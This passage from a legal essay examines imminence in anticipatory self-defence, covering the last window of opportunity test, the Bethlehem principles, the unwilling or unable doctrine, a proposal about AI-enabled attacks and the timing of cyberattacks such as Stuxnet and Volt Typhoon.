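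### Two attacks compared

Suppose a government obtains a genuine order, signed by its neighbour's leader, to fire missiles at the government's capital in three weeks. The missiles work. They are in an open depot today, but tonight crews will move them into tunnels that the government's bombs cannot reach. The government has no defences that could stop the missiles after launch. The neighbour has refused to talk, and a permanent member of the Security Council has promised a veto.

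Under a purely temporal test, the government may not bomb the depot today, because an attack three weeks away is not about to happen. By the time the attack is imminent, the government will have a right to stop it but no means to. Under the last window test, it may bomb the depot now if the order shows that the neighbour is committed to attacking. The three weeks still matter as evidence, because the leader could cancel the order or an ally could talk him out of it. An order for next month is therefore weaker proof of an attack than an order for tomorrow.

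Now suppose the neighbour will launch explosive drones in an hour. They are slow, and the defender can reliably jam them at any point in their long flight over the sea. The attack is imminent on a temporal test but not on the last window test, because the defender loses nothing by waiting.

A supporter of the temporal test would still not allow the defender to bomb the launch site, because jamming makes that unnecessary. Noam Lubell, whose work O'Meara discusses, separates imminence from necessity in this way. In his view, an attack can be imminent even when a peaceful alternative makes force unlawful. The two tests therefore give the same result for the drones and different results for the missiles.

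The last window test can be stricter than a temporal test. Suppose jamming fails and only bombing the launch site will stop the drones, but bombing will work as well in fifty minutes as it would now. A temporal test arguably allows the defender to bomb at once. Under the last window test, the defender should wait for most of the hour, allowing some margin for error, because the neighbour might stand down. Supporters of the last window test seldom mention this restriction, since they usually rely on the test to justify acting early.

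### The argument for the test

The argument begins with the purpose of self-defence, which is to let a state protect itself. The right is useless to a state that may act only once it can no longer protect itself. The next premise is the factual claim that the chance to stop an attack may pass well before the attack begins, as it does with the missiles. The last is that a capable and committed attacker will attack anyway, so waiting deprives the victim of its defence without improving the prospects for peace. It follows that a state may use force at the last moment when force can still work, however distant the attack is.

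People who hold the restrictive view reject the starting point, because they do not think the purpose of self-defence can override the words "if an armed attack occurs". Those who accept anticipatory self-defence have more difficulty rejecting it, since they already agree that a state need not wait to be attacked first. Heller has some sympathy with that idea where the attack is close in time, but he replies that many absurd rules of international law are still the law. This is a fair answer to Schmitt's claim about what the law is, but it is not a reason to keep an absurd rule.

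The factual premise is hard to dispute. Brandis supported it with the example of a cyber operation that an attacker could launch in a split second. Older weapons can create the same problem if the attacker can hide or shelter them.

The main difficulty with the last window test is showing that the attacker is committed to attacking. When an attack is close, the attacker has little time left to change its mind, and the defender can usually see its preparations. Under a temporal test, closeness therefore serves as a rough guarantee that the attack is real. The last window test does not require closeness, so the defender needs other proof of the attacker's commitment.

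### Proving commitment

Adil Haque, another legal scholar, criticised the Australian position on the website Just Security in 2017, pointing out that Brandis had not explained what "clearly committed" means. It might mean a general intention or capacity to attack, or the planning or preparation of a specific attack. The missile order would satisfy any of these readings, but a hostile government that is building up its forces and has often said that its neighbour should not exist would satisfy only the loosest.

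Brandis required only a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, formed in good faith on all the evidence available at the time. Haque doubts that this standard of proof is high enough, since a mistaken strike breaches the Charter and typically kills or injures people. He suggests requiring overwhelming evidence, or at least a preponderance of reliable evidence.

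Another difficulty is that a state usually has to know roughly when an attack will come to recognise its last chance to act, although the test was supposed to make timing less important. In one of Brandis's own examples, a government is certain that terrorists have planted bombs somewhere on its territory that they can set off from abroad. The group's members usually stop talking on their mobile phones at some point before a detonation, and they have just gone quiet. Brandis asked whether this was the last window and declined to answer in the abstract. The group's commitment is hardly in doubt, since the bombs are in place. But the government does not know when they will explode, so it cannot tell whether it will have another chance tomorrow.

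A government's claim is also hard to check afterwards. If the strike succeeds, the attack never happens, and the intelligence behind the decision usually stays secret. O'Meara gives the example of the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. President Trump said Soleimani had been planning attacks on four American embassies, but his defence secretary said he had seen no evidence of that.

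O'Meara thinks the difficulty of proof will prevent much abuse. The further off an attack is, the harder it is to show that it will happen, and the more time there is for the attacker to relent or the Security Council to step in. Few distant attacks should therefore justify self-defence. The need for proof would restrain a government that expected a sceptical court to examine its evidence. But governments make these decisions themselves, usually in secret, and a government that believes its last chance is passing has a reason to act before the evidence improves.

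An attacker's commitment is easiest to show when it has struck before. O'Meara argues that the burden of proof is then lighter, because the earlier attacks have established intention and capability. The test is also least needed in these cases, since most lawyers already accept that a victim may act to prevent the next attack.

### Does commitment rule out preventive force?

Supporters of the test say the commitment requirement keeps it from being too loose. In Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025), Schmitt writes that a state must show that its adversary has the capability and intent to attack, and that its own window for effective defence is closing. If any of these is missing, force is preventive and unlawful. He adds that no state may attack another solely because the other is about to acquire a threatening capability. Brandis likewise rejected force against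 threats that "have not yet crystallised".

This reply works well in some cases. A closing window alone would have given Israel a good case for bombing the Osirak reactor, but Iraq had not decided to attack. Schmitt likewise rejected Russia's claim that it had invaded Ukraine in self-defence, because Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia.

The reply is only as strong as the proof of commitment its supporters demand, and Schmitt now demands less. In 2003 he required near certainty, but in 2025 he wrote that a state may tolerate more uncertainty about its adversary's capabilities and intentions where the harm could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons or large cyberattacks. A government responsible for millions of lives would probably reason this way. But Schmitt has relaxed the requirement in the cases where governments are most tempted to use preventive force, because they fear a catastrophe.

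### Weak defences and early rights

A state's weakness can make its last window of opportunity come earlier. Schmitt accepted this in 2003, writing that weak states may lawfully act sooner than strong ones against an identical threat because delay puts them at greater risk. In the missile example, a state with no missile defences could bomb the depot three weeks early, while a state with good defences would have to wait.

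Schmitt could reply that both states have the same right to an effective defence but need different things to achieve it. That is reasonable if a country is small or poor, but less convincing if its government chose not to buy air defences or ignored the danger while there was time to negotiate. One could read the necessity requirement as counting such failures against the defender, but neither Schmitt's formula nor Brandis's includes such a rule.

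A state's defensive measures can also close the window. A state that fears being bombed will move its missiles underground, and its neighbour may then claim that the last chance to destroy them is passing. The neighbour should still have to prove that the state is committed to attacking, but sheltering missiles can look much like preparing to use them. Heller asks whether a state with few weapons that can destroy buried targets may therefore act much earlier than the United States, which has many.

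### O'Meara and the collapse into necessity

O'Meara's 2022 article is the most sustained attempt to work out how the test affects the law. He examines how Britain, the United States and Australia explain imminence, and calls their approach "contextual imminence", a term he takes from the legal scholar Christian Henderson. This approach includes the last window of opportunity, and treats timing as one consideration among several, alongside the likelihood and gravity of the attack and the alternatives to force. O'Meara sees sense in this, because terrorists often have no fixed timetable, and because a distant danger is no less real if the only chance to avert it is about to pass.

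The idea has some support in another area of law. In 1997 the ICJ decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, in which Hungary relied on the plea of necessity, a separate excuse for breaking an obligation. The judges said that a peril in the distant future could be "imminent" if it was certain and inevitable. O'Meara mentions the passage but accepts Lubell's warning against simply transferring it to the law on the use of force.

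O'Meara then argues that contextual imminence is the same requirement as necessity. If an attack is imminent because the defender must act now or lose its chance, then asking whether the attack is imminent is asking whether force is necessary now. He writes that imminence does "no additional or independent legal work". Some governments seem to have treated the two as equivalent in the Osirak debate. The United States said it considered the strike a breach of the Charter solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. O'Meara also points out that Webster's word "instant" described the necessity of self-defence, not the attack. He suggests that lawyers might stop describing armed attacks as imminent.

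O'Meara finds this merger mostly reassuring. Necessity is an established and demanding requirement, and he believes it rules out force against vague future threats because some peaceful alternative will always remain. But necessity alone does not rule out every such use of force. A state might fear that its rival will one day build a terrible weapon, and bombing a factory now might be the only way to prevent it. Force would be necessary in that sense, even though nobody has planned an attack. O'Meara excludes such cases by requiring a "positively identified future armed attack", a condition that is separate from necessity and close to what Schmitt means by commitment. If lawyers abandoned the word "imminent", they would still need to establish that there is an attack to defend against.

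### Which states have adopted it

Australia has adopted the test most clearly. It repeated Brandis's formula in a statement that the United Nations published in 2021 alongside other governments' views on international law in cyberspace.

Britain's position is similar but less explicit. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, set it out in a January 2017 speech, and Brandis said that Australia agreed with him. O'Meara reads Wright as allowing force against an identifiable threat before the last clear opportunity to act disappears. Haque complained that Wright had not clearly distinguished an attack that is about to happen from a need to act at once, and thought Brandis was clearer on this.

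Schmitt says the United States adopted the last window approach well over a decade ago. The American statement that O'Meara examines most closely is less specific. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said an attack could be imminent even without specific evidence of its location or precise nature, provided there was a reasonable and objective basis for that conclusion. That passage is about how much a state must know and does not mention a last window. The Bethlehem principles, which all three governments have endorsed, provide a stronger link, since one of their factors is whether the defender will have other opportunities to act effectively. Heller would probably count Israel as a supporter too, because its letter to the Security Council about the 2025 strikes on Iran used the phrase "last window of opportunity".

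Other governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack without defining "imminent". O'Meara's examples include Estonia, Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey. Wright hinted that Canada and New Zealand might share the British view, but when O'Meara wrote, neither had publicly confirmed it.

Heller contrasts these four supporters with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers restated their restrictive view of Article 51 in 2019. Nicholas Tsagourias, who defends the test, has argued that the supporters' views should not be dismissed merely because other states have not set out their own. Heller answers that a few states cannot create customary law unless the rest acquiesce, and that most of the rest have objected.

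O'Meara records that three members of the Non-Aligned Movement, India, Iran and South Africa, have invoked or recognised a right to act against imminent attacks or threats. India did so in 2019 to justify an air strike on a militant camp in Pakistan. The three states' positions slightly weaken Heller's evidence for the restrictive view, but they do not support Schmitt's view, because none of them endorsed the last window test.

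Schmitt concedes that the test reinterprets the right of self-defence. He calls this "interpretive adaptation" and considers it legitimate when circumstances have changed in unforeseen ways, so long as the state acts in good faith, respects the purpose of the rule and avoids manifestly unreasonable results. So far, too few other states have accepted the new reading for the test to count as customary law. O'Meara, who is more sympathetic to it than Heller, also doubts that contextual imminence is the accepted standard.

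He therefore wants governments to say what they mean by "imminence". Without a shared definition, he argues, outsiders cannot judge whether a strike was lawful, and allies fighting together may disagree about when they can act. He thinks Britain, the United States and Australia should lead, since they have already published their views. But none of them had made clear how it weighs the factors it takes from Bethlehem.

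## The Bethlehem principles

Daniel Bethlehem, a British barrister, was the Foreign Office's legal adviser from 2006 to 2011. In 2012 he published sixteen principles on when a state may use force to defend itself against non-state actors, meaning groups, companies or people not acting for a state. Principle 8 lists factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent, including how soon it would come and whether the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. A government weighs all the factors together, so it need not show that the attack is minutes away or that no later chance of defence will remain.

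### Where the principles came from

Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, described two debates that began before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scholars argued in public about using force against groups such as Al Qaeda, while government lawyers discussed the same questions, mostly in private, because they had to advise on real operations. Bethlehem thought the private discussions mattered for customary law because they influenced what states did and what they believed they were entitled to do. Deeks (2013), in *Readings*, an early notice on the website Lawfare, called Bethlehem's article important and said it identified a gap between the scholarship and what states needed and did.

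Bethlehem published the principles on his own responsibility, to start a wider debate, but said that detailed discussions with government lawyers had informed them (quoted in Wilmshurst and Wood, 2013, *Self-Defense Against Nonstate Actors*). According to a later British attorney general, these were foreign ministry, defence ministry and military lawyers from several states with experience of such operations. Wilmshurst and Wood knew government legal work well, as both had been Foreign Office lawyers and Wood was Bethlehem's predecessor as legal adviser. Readers outside government could not tell how far the participants in the discussions had agreed or whether any had objected.

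Their comment was one of seven that the *American Journal of International Law* published in 2013. In another, the American scholar Michael Glennon objected that the principles replaced the practice of all states with the legal opinions of the powerful ones. He added that Bethlehem had mistaken a division among states for a division among scholars. The Non-Aligned Movement's statements on Article 51 support Glennon here. A defender of the principles could answer that customary law gives extra weight to the states a rule particularly affects, and that the states fighting these groups are clearly among them. But a rule about cross-border strikes affects the countries where the strikes land at least as much, and nothing in Bethlehem's account suggests that those countries' lawyers had an equal say.

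Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame denied that there was a gap to fill, because international law already had clear principles on force against non-state actors. Bethlehem's complaint was that the scholarly debate had not given governments rules they could apply to the threats they faced. Both could be right, because a rule can be clear even if some governments refuse to follow it.

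Bethlehem replied in *Principles of Self-Defense* (2013) that he disagreed with much of his critics' writing but was glad the debate had become public.

### The five factors

Principle 8 tells a government to consider "all relevant circumstances" and names five.

The first factor is the nature and immediacy of the threat. "Immediacy" here means how soon the attack will come, although lawyers usually use the word for the rule against responding too late. This is the only factor that directly concerns time. If the attack is months away, that counts against the claim, but the other factors can outweigh it. Bethlehem did not define the "nature" of a threat, but it presumably covers things like the weapon and who has it.

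The next factor is the probability of an attack. Bethlehem set no minimum, so it is unclear whether a government must think an attack is likely or only possible.

A government also considers whether the expected attack belongs to a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity. If a group has bombed three embassies and is watching a fourth, its record is good evidence that it can carry out another bombing and intends to. This factor is consistent with the common view that a victim may act to prevent the next attack. But a group's history can make every later attack it plans seem imminent, including one that its members have barely discussed. The factor also does not help a government facing an adversary that has never attacked anyone.

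The next factor is the likely scale of the attack, including the injury, loss or damage it would cause "in the absence of mitigating action". Suppose a cyberattack would black out a city for a week unless engineers disconnected one control system, which they can do in an hour. If disconnection counts as mitigating action, a state applying this factor would assess the threat as a week-long blackout. The requirement of necessity must then correct for this, because it bars a state from using force when an engineer can solve the problem. Bethlehem included that requirement in an earlier principle, which makes force a last resort.

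The last factor is the likelihood of other opportunities for effective self-defence that would cause less serious collateral harm. It resembles the last window of opportunity test but can support earlier force. Suppose a bomb-maker is in a crowded market today and will be driving alone through a desert tomorrow, still days before the planned attack. Both approaches favour waiting. If he is instead alone today and in the market tomorrow, the government still has another chance under the last window test and should arguably wait, although a supporter of the test might say that a strike on a crowded market is no real opportunity. Bethlehem's factor favours acting today, because tomorrow's strike would kill bystanders.

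Scale and collateral harm, which are both factors in Principle 8, have little to do with imminence in the ordinary sense of an attack being about to happen. Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer complained in their reply that Bethlehem had left necessity, imminence and proportionality ambiguous. Principle 8 is ambiguous because it mixes facts about the coming attack with facts about the available responses and does not rank them. Lawyers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the attack was imminent. Bethlehem's reply cites several studies of necessity and proportionality, but more literature on those requirements would not settle how much weight a government should give each factor.

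### How much a government must know

Principle 8 also provides that an attack can be imminent even if the defender has no specific evidence of where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided there is "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that it is imminent. Lord Goldsmith said much the same about unknown targets in 2004.

The rule makes sense in some cases. Suppose a government intercepts an order sending five trained bombers to its capital to attack targets of their own choosing. It knows that an attack is coming but not where. Now suppose a group hates the country and owns explosives but has made no plan. The government does not know the target here either, because there is none. Not knowing the target is consistent with a real attack but is not evidence of one, and a careless official could mistake the second situation for the first.

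Wright (2017), in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, defended the rule, arguing that terrorists are often opportunists without fixed plans and that a state should not have to identify the exact target before protecting its citizens. He also extended it to timing. Bethlehem mentioned only the place and precise nature of an attack, while Wright said a state need not identify the "specific target and timing". This is a bigger concession, because a government that does not know when an attack will come also finds it harder to judge how soon it must act.

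In its response to the speech, *Most significant shift in a generation*, Rights Watch (UK) called the British position legally unsubstantiated and argued that a threat must be specific and identifiable as well as immediate. Wright could accept "identifiable" if it meant that a known group had decided to attack, but not if it meant that the target was known. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which meaning the critics intend.

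The phrase "reasonable and objective basis" is meant to prevent guesswork. A government needs grounds that other people could examine and find persuasive, not just a sincere belief. In a footnote, Bethlehem also required that the government be able to support its conclusion reliably, with a high degree of confidence, using credible information and everything reasonably available to it. This demanding standard answers some of the concern about unknown targets, but it doesn't specify who checks whether a government has met it.

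Rona and Wala (2013), two lawyers at the American organisation Human Rights First, raised the right to life and the duty of due process before a state kills. A later review is no remedy for someone killed by mistake. Bethlehem replied in a footnote that nothing in the principles would presumptively exclude human rights law where it applied. This answers the charge that he had meant to displace human rights law, but it leaves open the practical question raised by Rona and Wala's objection, which is what due process requires when a government has a few hours to decide whether to kill a suspected bomber abroad.

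### Adoption in Washington and London

The Obama administration was the first to endorse the reasoning of Principle 8. Wright dates its public endorsement to Brian Egan's speech of April 2016. That December, the White House published a report on the legal framework for American military operations, which President Obama introduced in his *Statement on Releasing the "Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks"* (2016). The report lists all five factors in Bethlehem's words and includes the rule about the place and nature of an attack.

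But the US administration used the factors more widely than Bethlehem, whose sixteen principles concern non-state actors. It applied them to the first use of force "against another State or on its territory", so they also cover an attack by a foreign army. A government usually has better ways of dealing with another government than with a hidden cell. It can warn, threaten or negotiate with the other government, which also has more to lose from attacking openly. Relaxing the time limit for attacks by states therefore needs a separate argument, which the passage listing the factors does not contain.

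The administration also took the position that once the United States has lawfully used force in self-defence against a group, it need not reassess imminence before each later strike, provided that hostilities have not ended. In a long campaign against one group, the factors may therefore matter only at the start. The Trump administration's March 2018 update, also called *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, left unchanged any topic it did not cover.

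Wright said in his speech that Britain "follows and endorses" Bethlehem's factors for attacks by non-state actors. He had advised on the 2015 strike in which British forces killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, but he declined to discuss particular cases. He turned the factors into questions that ministers ask: how certain the attack is, how soon it could come, how large it would be, whether this could be the last clear opportunity to act, and whether anything else could credibly prevent it. His version is closer to the last window test than Bethlehem's text, because it refers to the last opportunity instead of comparing the collateral harm of different ones.

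Wright denied that any of this allowed force against more remote threats, or force to stop a threat from arising. He acknowledged that some states feared abuse by aggressive neighbours. His denial is a clear statement of British policy, but the same limit is harder to find in the five factors, since a remote threat can score highly on several of them.

### A small chance of a million deaths

Suppose a government learns of two plots abroad. A militant cell has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out a bombing that would kill ten people. Another group has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a disease that would kill a million. Real intelligence is rarely so precise.

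One way to combine probability and scale is to multiply them:

- Bombing: 0.9 × 10 = 9 expected deaths.
- Disease: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

By this measure the disease is about 1,100 times as serious as the bombing, even though the disease attack will probably never happen. It would remain the more serious threat if its probability fell to one in 100,000, which would still mean ten expected deaths. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a one-in-100,000 chance from one ten times smaller, yet that difference would determine which threat ranks as more serious.

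Counting the strike's victims does not necessarily change the answer. Suppose bombing the laboratory would certainly prevent the disease attack and kill a hundred people. The expected net saving is still 9,900 lives. But in 99 cases out of 100, the government would kill a hundred people to prevent an attack that would never have happened. A health minister might accept such odds when deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine, but self-defence is supposed to be a response to an attack, and in this case there is almost certainly no attack to respond to.

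Bethlehem listed both the probability and the scale of an attack as factors, without setting a minimum for either. He did not tell governments to multiply the two, but a government could reasonably think that a very large harm makes up for a low probability. Schmitt took a similar view in 2025, writing that states may tolerate more uncertainty when the harm could be catastrophic.

Whether the demand for high confidence prevents this depends on what the government must be confident about. If it must be highly confident that the attack will happen unless someone stops it, a 1 per cent chance is not enough, however many people might die. If it must only be highly confident in its overall conclusion that the attack is "imminent", the demand may be no obstacle. Analysts could be very sure that the chance is 1 per cent and that the disease would kill a million people, then weigh the factors and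 conclude, with excellent evidence, that the attack is imminent.

The text permits either reading, since the phrase concerns the basis for concluding that an attack is imminent, and that conclusion depends partly on probability. Another footnote favours the stricter reading. In it, Bethlehem defined conduct as "threatening" if a government has a reasonable and objective basis to infer that the actor is able to complete it and intends to. A group that has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to attack does not meet that definition. Whether an AI system could have such an intention is a separate problem.

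The source of the uncertainty also matters. Suppose instead that the group has resolved to release its disease tomorrow, and the only doubt is whether the disease will spread, which scientists give a 1 per cent chance. The expected deaths are the same as before, but the government can now be highly confident that an attack is coming, so its case for self-defence is much stronger. It would still have to show that an attack likely to fail is grave enough to count as an armed attack. Simply multiplying probability by deaths treats the two cases as identical, which is a good reason not to use that method.

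The safest fix would be to require a government to show with high confidence that an adversary was going to attack before it could consider how much harm the attack would do. Neither government's endorsement includes this rule. Wright spoke of "a sufficient level of confidence to justify action", and the level that counts as sufficient could easily fall as the expected number of deaths rises.

### Consent and the unwilling or unable doctrine

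An imminent attack by a non-state actor raises a second problem, because the group is usually in a country that has not attacked anyone. Principles 10 to 12 deal with that country, the host state.

Principle 10 begins by prohibiting a state from using force against a non-state actor in a host state without the host's consent, which the state must make reasonable efforts in good faith to obtain. Consent is unnecessary if the Security Council has authorised the force. Bethlehem's later principles accept general or implied consent, which suits governments that tolerate foreign strikes but do not want to admit it.

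Principles 11 and 12 set out the exceptions to the requirement for the host state's consent. Principle 11 applies if the host state is colluding with the group or is otherwise unwilling to restrain it, and Principle 12 applies if the host state is unable to do so. In both cases the defending state must have no other effective means reasonably available, and must have a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion about the host state. Together these exceptions make up the "unwilling or unable" doctrine.

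Bethlehem also excused a state from asking for the host state's consent where the request would probably undermine its defence, for instance by revealing the plan or causing delay. Concern about leaks was one reason the United States did not tell Pakistan before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Delay is a more troubling excuse because it depends on the speed of the attack, not on the host state's conduct. A friendly and competent government could lose its right to refuse just because there was no time to contact it. On a narrow reading, the excuse would not apply if one telephone call could get the host state's police to switch off a server, because asking would then help the defence.

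Tladi (2013), then a South African government lawyer and professor, replied to Principle 12 in *The Nonconsenting Innocent State*. He objected to force in the territory of a state that has not agreed to it, is not responsible for the attack and has no legal connection to the attackers' conduct. This is the hardest case for the doctrine, because a state that is unable to stop the attackers may have done its best and, unlike an unwilling state, done nothing wrong.

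The ICJ's decisions mostly favour Tladi. Its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory described Article 51 as concerning an attack by one state against another. In the Congo case a year later, the court found that the rebel raids on Uganda were not attributable to Congo, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo on that basis. But it left open whether international law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Bethlehem's reply cites the 2004 opinion, an article on the *Oil Platforms* judgment by William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, and several studies of state practice against terrorists. State practice is his best evidence, especially the broad acceptance of the American response to 11 September 2001. But that response supports Principle 12 less than it appears to, because the Taliban government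 was sheltering Al Qaeda and was at least unwilling to stop it.

Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian lawyer and diplomat, doubted that new principles were necessary. The law already distinguishes between a host state's responsibility for an attack and a victim's right to defend itself, and he thought lawyers could make more use of that distinction. Its advantage over Bethlehem's scheme is that a government can act against a group without accusing the host state of wrongdoing. It does less to answer Tladi's concern about innocent states, which would still suffer attacks on their territory.

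In its 2016 report, the Obama administration said that a state might be "unable" if, for example, it has lost control of the area where the group operates, and "unwilling" if it harbours the group and refuses to act. The administration treated the "unable or unwilling" doctrine as an application of necessity, since a state has no need to use force abroad if the government there will deal with the threat.

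### A proposal for AI

In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a note in Georgetown University's international law journal, Terranova (2023) considers how the doctrine would apply when non-state groups use AI in their attacks. She is concerned about the word "unable". She expects methods of attack to spread faster than defences, which require a lot of money and skilled labour. Many of the poorest countries struggle to provide affordable broadband, so they probably could not stop a group with AI weapons. Under the present doctrine, almost any such group would expose its host state to foreign strikes.

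Terranova illustrates this with a terrorist group in one of the world's poorest states that launches a swarm of partly autonomous drones at crowds in a rich country. The host government cannot defeat the swarm, but the rich country may have the weapons to find and stop it. Under Principle 12, the rich country could strike on its own. Terranova would in effect remove the host state's inability as a ground for force. The rich country would have to offer help first, and could use force without consent only if the host state refused both to deal with the threat and to accept help reasonably likely to defeat it.

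If states keep the word, she would at least require the defending state to show that it can deal with the group better than the host state can. The doctrine does not require this today, which is odd, because a defending state that also cannot stop the attack has no good reason to use force.

Terranova also surveys government positions, relying largely on a 2016 study by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks. They counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the doctrine, among them the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa had endorsed it by implication. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to its use against Islamic State in Syria, and many others, including France and India, had used force or defended it on unclear grounds. Russia is among the ten, but its record is poor evidence that it believes in the rule. In 2002 it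 complained, with Georgia in mind, that some governments were unable or unwilling to control terrorists on their territory, but in 2014 it said strikes without Syria's consent or Security Council authorisation were unlawful.

Terranova's evidence that groups would turn to AI was weaker. She relied on their enthusiasm for drones, citing a count of 440 drone attacks, nearly all between August 2016 and March 2020, and conceded there was no evidence yet of a non-state group using AI directly in an attack. Her argument about poor countries doesn't require an exact forecast, but it does depend on where the group and its computers are. A group in a poor country might rent computing power in a rich one, whose government could order the provider to cut the group off.

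Terranova's proposal protects weak states less than it first appears to. The host may limit the help it accepts, for example by allowing technical assistance but no foreign troops. But if the defender works with the host and decides that this is not enough, it may take further action without the host's approval. The defender therefore still judges whether the host is unable to deal with the threat, but at a later stage. The main gain is that the defender must offer help and try cooperation before it attacks, which would make a false claim of necessity harder to sustain. These steps take time, however, and a group's drones or malicious code may leave very little. Unless states also narrow Bethlehem's exception for delay, a defender with only minutes to act could skip the offer.

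## Imminence when a cyberattack takes minutes

A cyberattack that could black out a region may take years to prepare and only seconds to carry out. Any test of imminence has to set a point on that timeline after which the victim may use force, even though the victim can usually see very little of the timeline.

### From first access to trigger

An attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the target's software), access to that flaw, and a payload (the code that does the damage), as Hayward (2017) explains in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*.

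The attacker first studies the target and looks for a flaw. It then gets in, over the internet if the system is connected, or through someone on the site if it is not. Once inside, it maps the network. The North Korean hackers who attacked Sony in 2014 spent more than two months on this. The attacker then writes, tests and plants a payload for the equipment it has found, and can wait as long as it likes. Finally, the payload can be triggered by a command from outside or by a condition that the code checks, such as a date.

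Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010, went through all these stages. Hayward cites an estimate that ten people would have needed two or three years to write the code. Its developers had to work out how much pressure would damage the rotors, and designed the code for a system of 984 linked machines. It reached the plant on a USB stick that a worker plugged in.

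Under a strict temporal test, such an attack becomes imminent just before the attacker triggers it. By then the victim has no new sign to see and no time to act. Hayward compares this to waiting for a man holding a bomb to press the button. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought this problem would usually make the traditional standard unworkable in cyberspace, so they adopted the last window of opportunity test.

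Few governments besides Australia have publicly followed them. Schmitt and Pakkam found that most national statements on cyberspace do not specify when an attack becomes imminent. France claims a right to respond before a cyberattack is triggered, but only if the triggering is both imminent and certain, so it could act only shortly beforehand and would need strong proof. The African Union's 55 members call anticipatory self-defence "controversial" and say that the exceptions to the ban on force should be read restrictively in the interests of peace and security. Schmitt and Pakkam think that rejecting anticipatory self-defence would contradict the prevailing view among states. But the African Union includes more than a quarter of the world's states, so its doubts are part of the evidence for what that view is.

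### Logic bombs and waiting malware

The Tallinn experts distinguished two kinds of malicious code that can be planted before an attack. A logic bomb goes off by itself when a set condition is met. The experts considered planting one an imminent armed attack if the condition is likely to occur, much like laying mines in a shipping lane. Other malware does nothing until someone sends it a command. The experts saw no imminent attack if the intruder is only acquiring the ability to attack later. If the intruder has decided to attack, the last window test applies.

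Suppose an attacker plants code that will shut down a nuclear reactor's cooling pumps at midnight on Friday. The attacker has already decided to strike, and the attack will happen unless someone stops it. Now suppose the same code waits for the attacker's order. The flaw, the payload and the possible damage are the same, but the order may never come. The two cases differ in whether the attacker has committed to the attack, which is the hardest part of the last window test to prove.

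Some triggers for planted code are harder to classify than a date. A state might plant code that disables its rival's power grid if the rival's navy enters a certain strait. The likelihood of the attack then depends on the rival, which could make it "imminent" by ordering its ships to sail. Such code looks more like a threat meant to deter than an attack already set in motion.

Real intrusions seldom show even this much about the intruder's plans. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. It had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage.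 China denies involvement.

An intruder who can read a control system's settings to learn how a power station works can often use the same account to change them, so seeing the access doesn't tell the victim its purpose. Even if the agencies were right about Volt Typhoon's purpose, they were describing something China might do if a war came. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) calls this "pre-positioning" and distinguishes it from acts that point to a committed attack. Pre-positioning gives a state the ability to attack later but does not necessarily signal that an attack is coming. On that view, the United States could not lawfully have used force over Volt Typhoon without evidence that China had decided to attack.

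Finding the code also tends to remove the need for force. Under the necessity requirement, a state must rely on passive defences, such as firewalls and software patches, if they will reliably stop the attack. O'Meara concludes that force in self-defence is unnecessary if engineers can delete the malware or close the flaw. As part of the American response to Volt Typhoon, the FBI obtained court approval to remove malicious code from hundreds of routers in the United States that the group was using to hide its traffic, and removed it.

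There are exceptions. A spy might report that the code is somewhere in a thousand substations without knowing where, or a clean-up might alert the attacker, who could then trigger whatever the engineers had not yet found. A strike on the attacker's computers could help if the code needs a command from them, but it would do nothing against a logic bomb, which needs no further instructions. So force is least useful against the planted code that most clearly counts as an imminent attack. It is more useful against code that awaits a command, but then the victim has to prove that the command is coming.

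### How much warning a victim gets

Hayward argues that victims are most likely to detect the gravest cyberattacks in advance. Attackers can flood a country's websites with traffic at short notice, as thousands of internet users in Russia did to Estonia in 2007, but such attacks almost never do enough harm to count as armed attacks. Code that destroys machinery has to be written for one target, which takes experts, money and long testing. The longer the project and the more people it involves, the more there is for an intelligence service to find.

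He also gives reasons why a planned attack may be less imminent than it first appears. Destructive code may work only once, because victims everywhere can study it and repair the flaw it exploits, so an attacker may hesitate to use it. The code may also fail. The United States reportedly tried a Stuxnet-style operation against North Korea's nuclear programme but could not get the code into the isolated network. A leader who learns of a plan may therefore have more time than the speed of the attack itself suggests.

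Hayward's argument usefully corrects the idea that cyberattacks come without warning. Long preparation gives spies more chances to detect an attack, but they may still miss it, since much of the work takes place on the attacker's own computers. Stuxnet is an awkward example for Hayward, because its developers spent years on it and Iran discovered it only after it had done damage. He also relies on American spending on sensors and military cyber teams, which most countries cannot match. O'Meara is more pessimistic. He points out that victims often notice malware only when it takes effect, not when it is planted, and by then anticipatory self-defence is redundant.

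Hayward tests his reading of the last window with three imagined threats to the American power grid:

- An adversary has penetrated the grid and finished its code. It could act at any moment, but there is no concrete reason to think it will do so soon. Hayward says the United States is clearly entitled to act.
- An adversary has announced that it will attack but has neither code nor access. Hayward says force is probably unlawful, because diplomacy and better defences could still work.
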